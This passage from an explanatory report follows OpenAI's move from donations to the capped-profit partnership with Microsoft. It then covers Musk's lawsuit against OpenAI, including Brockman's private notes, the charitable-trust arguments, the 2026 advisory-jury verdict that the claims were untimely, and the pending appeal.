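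The venture Altman described in March 2018 was not yet OpenAI LP, and the deal with Microsoft took another 16 months. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the partnership, with rights to up to $20 billion in profits. That cap was 20 times its investment, compared with 100 times for Khosla. The $1 billion was 50 times Musk's annual grants and more than seven times all the donations OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020.

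Besides a claim on profits, Microsoft got a separate agreement to build OpenAI a supercomputer and be the only supplier of cloud computing to both the nonprofit and the partnership, so much of its money probably came back as payment for computing. It also received an exclusive license to commercialize one OpenAI model for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source.

Brockman defended the partnership in an interview with Fortune (2019), saying that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology and would refuse if a license ran against its mission. OpenAI may have kept the choice of which model to license, but it had already promised to license one to Microsoft and had accepted that a commercial partner could keep a model closed for a time.

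Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, with its return on each initially capped at six times the investment. It invested a further $750 million in late 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit still controls the corporation, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in it.

### Whether Musk's exit led to OpenAI LP

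The founders were interested in a for-profit before the missed grant and Musk's resignation. All four had discussed one by the summer of 2017, and Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted Musk's terms that September. If they had accepted, OpenAI would probably have had a for-profit company more than a year before it announced OpenAI LP, with Musk in control at the start.

OpenAI would have needed computing power whoever sat on its board. Sutskever had already estimated in July 2017 that AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware. In 2019, Fortune published *OpenAI will need more capital than any non profit has ever raised*.

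At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI could have raised its capital from philanthropists, pointing out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman answered that he did not believe he could get $200 billion into a nonprofit that way. He was referring to the value of the nonprofit's stake in the company by 2026, so the figure is the wrong one for judging a decision made in 2018. Stanford's $3 billion would have easily covered the $150 million that Brockman wanted for 2018, but not Sutskever's $10 billion, and OpenAI had no alumni to ask for donations.

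Molo's argument is somewhat persuasive because OpenAI tried only briefly to raise donations. Altman was describing a commercial venture to Microsoft by March 2018, about four months after the founders had decided to try raising money for the nonprofit. But fundraising went poorly that year, and Brockman had found potential backers much more eager to invest than to donate.

The loss of Musk's cash explains the shortage at the end of 2017 but very little of what followed. If he had resumed his grants in full, OpenAI would have raised about $70 million in 2018, still $30 million below its goal.

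Khosla, however, traces his own investment to Musk's larger promise. He says Musk balked at a pledged $1 billion, insisted on control and held Altman's team "hostage", which sent Altman looking for another backer. Khosla took no part in the 2017 talks and made a great deal of money from his investment. Still, the $867 million that Musk would have owed on a literal reading of his promise would have covered nearly six years of funding at Brockman's upper bound, and it was not far short of what Microsoft invested in 2019. With that much in donations, OpenAI could have put off selling stakes for several years.

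The founders probably no longer expected the promised money when Musk left. In his November 2017 notes on a conversation with Zilis, Brockman wrote that Musk of course would not risk his personal money or give up on Mars. The promise had probably lost its practical value months before Musk resigned, so the resignation itself made little difference to the money OpenAI could expect from him.

The effect of losing Musk's reputation is harder to measure. Altman testified that people wondered what the departure would mean for OpenAI's funding and whether Musk would take revenge, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Some donors may have stayed away for that reason. But Musk's name had not brought in much money while he was there. By Brockman's account, Musk complained in November 2017 that he had tried hard to win over Bill Gates, who never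 stopped by the office, and predicted that anyone who saw a $10 billion figure would "run to the hills". He still supported the attempt, and said he would happily give donors grand titles and reduce his own.

Musk's exit contributed to the creation of OpenAI LP most directly by ending the deadlock over control. Brockman wrote in November 2017 that he could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight" with Musk. OpenAI has since acknowledged that his departure would have made it easier to settle on a structure for raising capital. His resignation left four board members: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who had favored a for-profit affiliate the year before, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Altman testified that the remaining board later approved the subsidiary.

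## What the lawsuits tested and what they left undecided

Musk first sued six years after he left the board, filing in California state court on February 29, 2024. He dropped the case on June 11, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. In August he filed a federal suit, which grew to 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied an injunction that would have halted OpenAI's restructuring, though Fortune (2025) reported that she was ready to hold a trial that fall. On January 15, 2026 she denied OpenAI's motion for summary judgment. The trial opened on April 28 and ended on May 18, when a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

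The case had narrowed by then. In April 2025 the judge put the antitrust claims on hold so that the charitable trust and contract claims could move faster (Miller, 2025, *Musk US battle against OpenAI, Microsoft moving quickly; antitrust claims stayed*). She dismissed the claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract. That October she made Musk choose between his claims of implied contract and unjust enrichment. He dropped the contract claim, so the "founding agreement" he had promised to prove never went to trial.

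### The assurances and Brockman's notes

Musk's case that his co-founders deceived him depends on what they told him after the for-profit talks collapsed. Altman emailed on September 21, 2017, that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Brockman told Zilis, for Musk's benefit, that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure", and Altman told her he was "great" with keeping it. In November, Brockman and Sutskever showed Musk their ideas for raising more donations. As late as January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground".

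In private Brockman was writing something else. Musk's lawyers obtained his electronic notes, which they call a diary, when the two sides exchanged documents before the trial. In September 2017 he called the negotiation "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and wondered, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On November 6, after breakfast with Sutskever, he concluded that "we truly want the b-corp". He went on:

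- "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit"
- "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie"
- "the true answer is that we want him out"

He expected that if OpenAI became a for-profit, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". After a meeting with Musk, he added that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

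OpenAI published longer extracts the day after the January 2026 ruling. Right after the line about a lie, Brockman wrote that he could instead tell Musk that he and Sutskever had concerns and "want to see the fundraising landscape". OpenAI says the commitment he was considering was to the conditions Musk had set in October, which included more board seats. Brockman and Sutskever never accepted those terms because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and convert later. In the same extracts, Sutskever has only "some pref for b-corp" and could be happy in a nonprofit, and Brockman writes that they would take the nonprofit over Tesla.

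OpenAI's reading of the line about a lie is more convincing, because Brockman was at least trying to avoid saying something that might turn out false. The remark about stealing the nonprofit is likewise a reason against converting without Musk. Musk's lawyers also shortened a quotation in which Brockman feared that Musk could accuse them of hiding that they still wanted a for-profit "just without him". The filing left out those last three words, which matter because Musk had wanted a for-profit himself.

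OpenAI's reply is less convincing on the assurances that Brockman and Altman did give. The company writes that "No one ever lied to Elon," but then denies only that anyone told him they had accepted his terms. It also says that Musk and his staff knew about the preference for a for-profit. If so, it is odd that Brockman thought Musk could correctly call them dishonest about it. OpenAI's version also omits text directly after that sentence, marking the gap with an ellipsis.

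The notes are good evidence of what Brockman wanted in November 2017, but weaker evidence about the assurances he and Altman had given more than six weeks earlier, in September. They provide little evidence of Altman's intentions. On November 6 Altman said he would help "figure out the b-corp" if the other two were not going to be happy with the nonprofit. The notes also do not prove that anyone had decided to convert. OpenAI announced its partnership 16 months later, after a year in which donations fell far short of its goal.

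Gonzalez Rogers found this enough to justify a trial, writing in the ruling on FindLaw that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman meant to deceive Musk. OpenAI had argued that Altman's enthusiasm only expressed how he felt at the time. Altman later testified that he never promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Snappr News' *Musk v. Altman*. The surviving messages support his testimony if a promise has to be explicit. None of them ruled out a for-profit forever, and a promise to try one's best allows for failure. But a donor could reasonably have taken the messages to mean that no one was working on an alternative.

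### What Musk knew about OpenAI LP

Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP on August 31, 2018, and a draft of the public announcement on March 6, 2019. Musk did not reply to either. People close to Musk also received information about the plans. When the news came out on March 11, Musk wrote to Altman and asked him to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm of OpenAI".

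That request is the most damaging document for Musk on timing. It shows that he knew in March 2019 that OpenAI had a for-profit arm, and that he asked for a correction about his own stake without objecting to the arm itself. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI argued that he had taken steps to protect his interests "without crying 'fraud' for years".

Musk answered that he had known of the for-profit but not its real terms. Altman had told him that Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla led the first round and that all the investors were clear "they should never expect a profit". That was a fair warning about risk but a misleading description of a deal in which early investors could get back 100 times their money. The judge found no evidence that Altman told Musk the specifics of the profit cap or that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's assets into the for-profit. Musk's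 lawyers called the cap "illusory" and the public disclosures "bare bones".

However, OpenAI's announcement had disclosed that limit and the move of most of the staff, so anyone who read it could see that the change was large. It would have been much harder to learn that the caps added up to more than $250 billion, or that the nonprofit's intellectual property had moved too.

### Why the payments helped and hurt him

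To prove fraud, Musk had to show that he believed the assurances and had reason to. OpenAI pointed to his testimony that he suspected in 2017 that he was being swindled. It added that he had stopped "significant funding" that August, a month before the assurances he complained of. He could hardly have given the quarterly grants because of statements made later.

Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that a suspicion in 2017 did not prove that Musk knew he could not trust his co-founders, especially as they kept reassuring him. He then donated millions of dollars, which she thought a jury could take as a sign that he believed them. Only about $10 million or $11 million of the $38 million he gave came after September 2017, all of it apparently for offices.

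The same payments also raised a problem with the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. California allows three years for fraud and two for Musk's type of unjust enrichment claim. The period can start later if the claimant had no reason to discover the wrong sooner, but it can start before he has proof. OpenAI cited case law under which it starts once the claimant learns facts that should make him suspicious enough to investigate.

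OpenAI argued that the time limit for Musk's fraud claim began running in either 2017 or 2019. It argued that his unjust enrichment claim arose no later than his last payment, on September 14, 2020, so a two-year limit would have expired in September 2022. Musk's reason for stopping his payments, the Microsoft license, weakened his case further because he had complained about the license publicly at the time.

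For his case to succeed, Musk therefore needed to have trusted his co-founders until September 2020, which would explain the payments, and then to have had no good reason to suspect a breach until August 2021, almost 11 months later. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually. Before the trial, he told the court that he had not discovered the full extent of the change until 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. At the trial he said he had realized it in late 2022, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Either date would have made the suit timely if the jury had accepted that he could not have known sooner. In January the judge had considered the evidence too contested to decide without a trial.

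### Whether a donor can enforce a charitable trust

A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated property for the specific charitable purpose it was given for. Musk argued that he gave his money on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. He first had to show that a donor may sue over such conditions.

Only the attorney general could once bring such a case in California. The state's supreme court widened the rule in 1964 to include people with a "special interest" in the trust. The 1959 edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, excluded the person who created the trust, but the current edition allows that person to sue. Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer version. She also relied on a 2005 case in which a court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, for failing to appoint a qualified person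 to a professorship the donor had endowed. OpenAI objected that California had never adopted the newer rule and that the 2005 donor had kept a right to take the gift back. The judge replied that the money in that case would have gone to another medical school, not to the donor.

Musk had a harder time showing that he had given the money for a specific purpose. A donation creates a trust of this kind only if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general use. OpenAI argued that his supposed conditions merely repeated its own published aims. In its founding certificate, it had promised only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which left it broad discretion. OpenAI had also reported no restricted gifts in its tax filings, and Musk, who had access to them, did not object. The judge thought a condition could be specific even if it matched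 the charity's mission, as when someone gives a research hospital money for medical research. But she left the question of whether Musk had set any conditions for trial.

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions. The jury never had to decide whether she was right. The judge's views on donor standing do not bind other courts, because they come from a trial court's pretrial ruling.

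### The verdict

Both sides had agreed to an advisory jury for all counts, MLex reported in April. Such a jury advises the judge, who makes the decision. Gonzalez Rogers also separated the questions of liability and remedies, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*.

The closing arguments were mostly about honesty. Molo told the jury that the defendants could not win unless it believed Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Eddy called Musk "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates". That was an exaggeration, since Brockman's notes and the 2018 email in which Microsoft's Kevin Scott wondered whether the donors knew gave Musk some support.

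The nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they did not need to decide the merits of his claims. They began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on May 18, and the courtroom deputy handed the judge a note at 10:23, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding at once, said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). The verdict interrupted a hearing on remedies. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed.

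The jury found that Musk had filed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late, and it stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Local News Matters explained that a third claim, that Microsoft had aided the breach of trust, failed because it depended on the first. The January ruling had also left fraud and constructive fraud for trial, but neither was among the claims the jury found late. The fraud allegation, for which Brockman's notes mattered most, therefore ended without a finding that anyone had lied.

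The American Bazaar lists three cut-off dates by count. August 5, 2021 is three years before the federal suit, which fits the charitable trust claim, and August 5, 2022 is two years before it, which fits the unjust enrichment claim. November 14, 2021 is three years before November 2024, when Musk amended his complaint, and probably applied to the claim against Microsoft.

For the earliest date, the jurors considered whether Musk should have realized that OpenAI was using its resources for something other than its mission or setting up a for-profit affiliate, according to *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit* (2026). A quick answer to that question is not surprising, because Musk had written to Altman about the "for-profit arm" more than two years before the cut-off. His argument about gradual change was better suited to the question of when he should have known how far the change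 had gone.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". He is right that neither the jury nor the judge decided whether his co-founders breached a trust, and OpenAI cannot fairly treat the verdict as clearing them. But a deadline for suing protects people who relied on an unchallenged arrangement. Microsoft alone committed $13 billion to OpenAI between Musk's email of March 2019 and his first suit.

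### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He called Judge Gonzalez Rogers an activist who had used the jury "as a fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That criticism is weak because his own lawyers had agreed to the advisory jury. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an article from the University of Western Australia, predicts that the court will keep to a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won on that point, he would still have to prove the breach.

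Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no final judgment or filed appeal. One possible reason is that a losing party in federal court must usually wait to appeal until the judge has dealt with every claim, and the May verdict covered only the first phase of the case.

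The second phase includes Musk's claims of antitrust violations, unfair competition and false advertising, and OpenAI's counterclaims against him for unfair competition and interfering with its business. Musk had alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft barred investors from funding rivals, but in March 2025 the judge saw no evidence of it. The first trial may have made his case harder, because the jury heard three weeks of testimony about how intensely AI companies compete.
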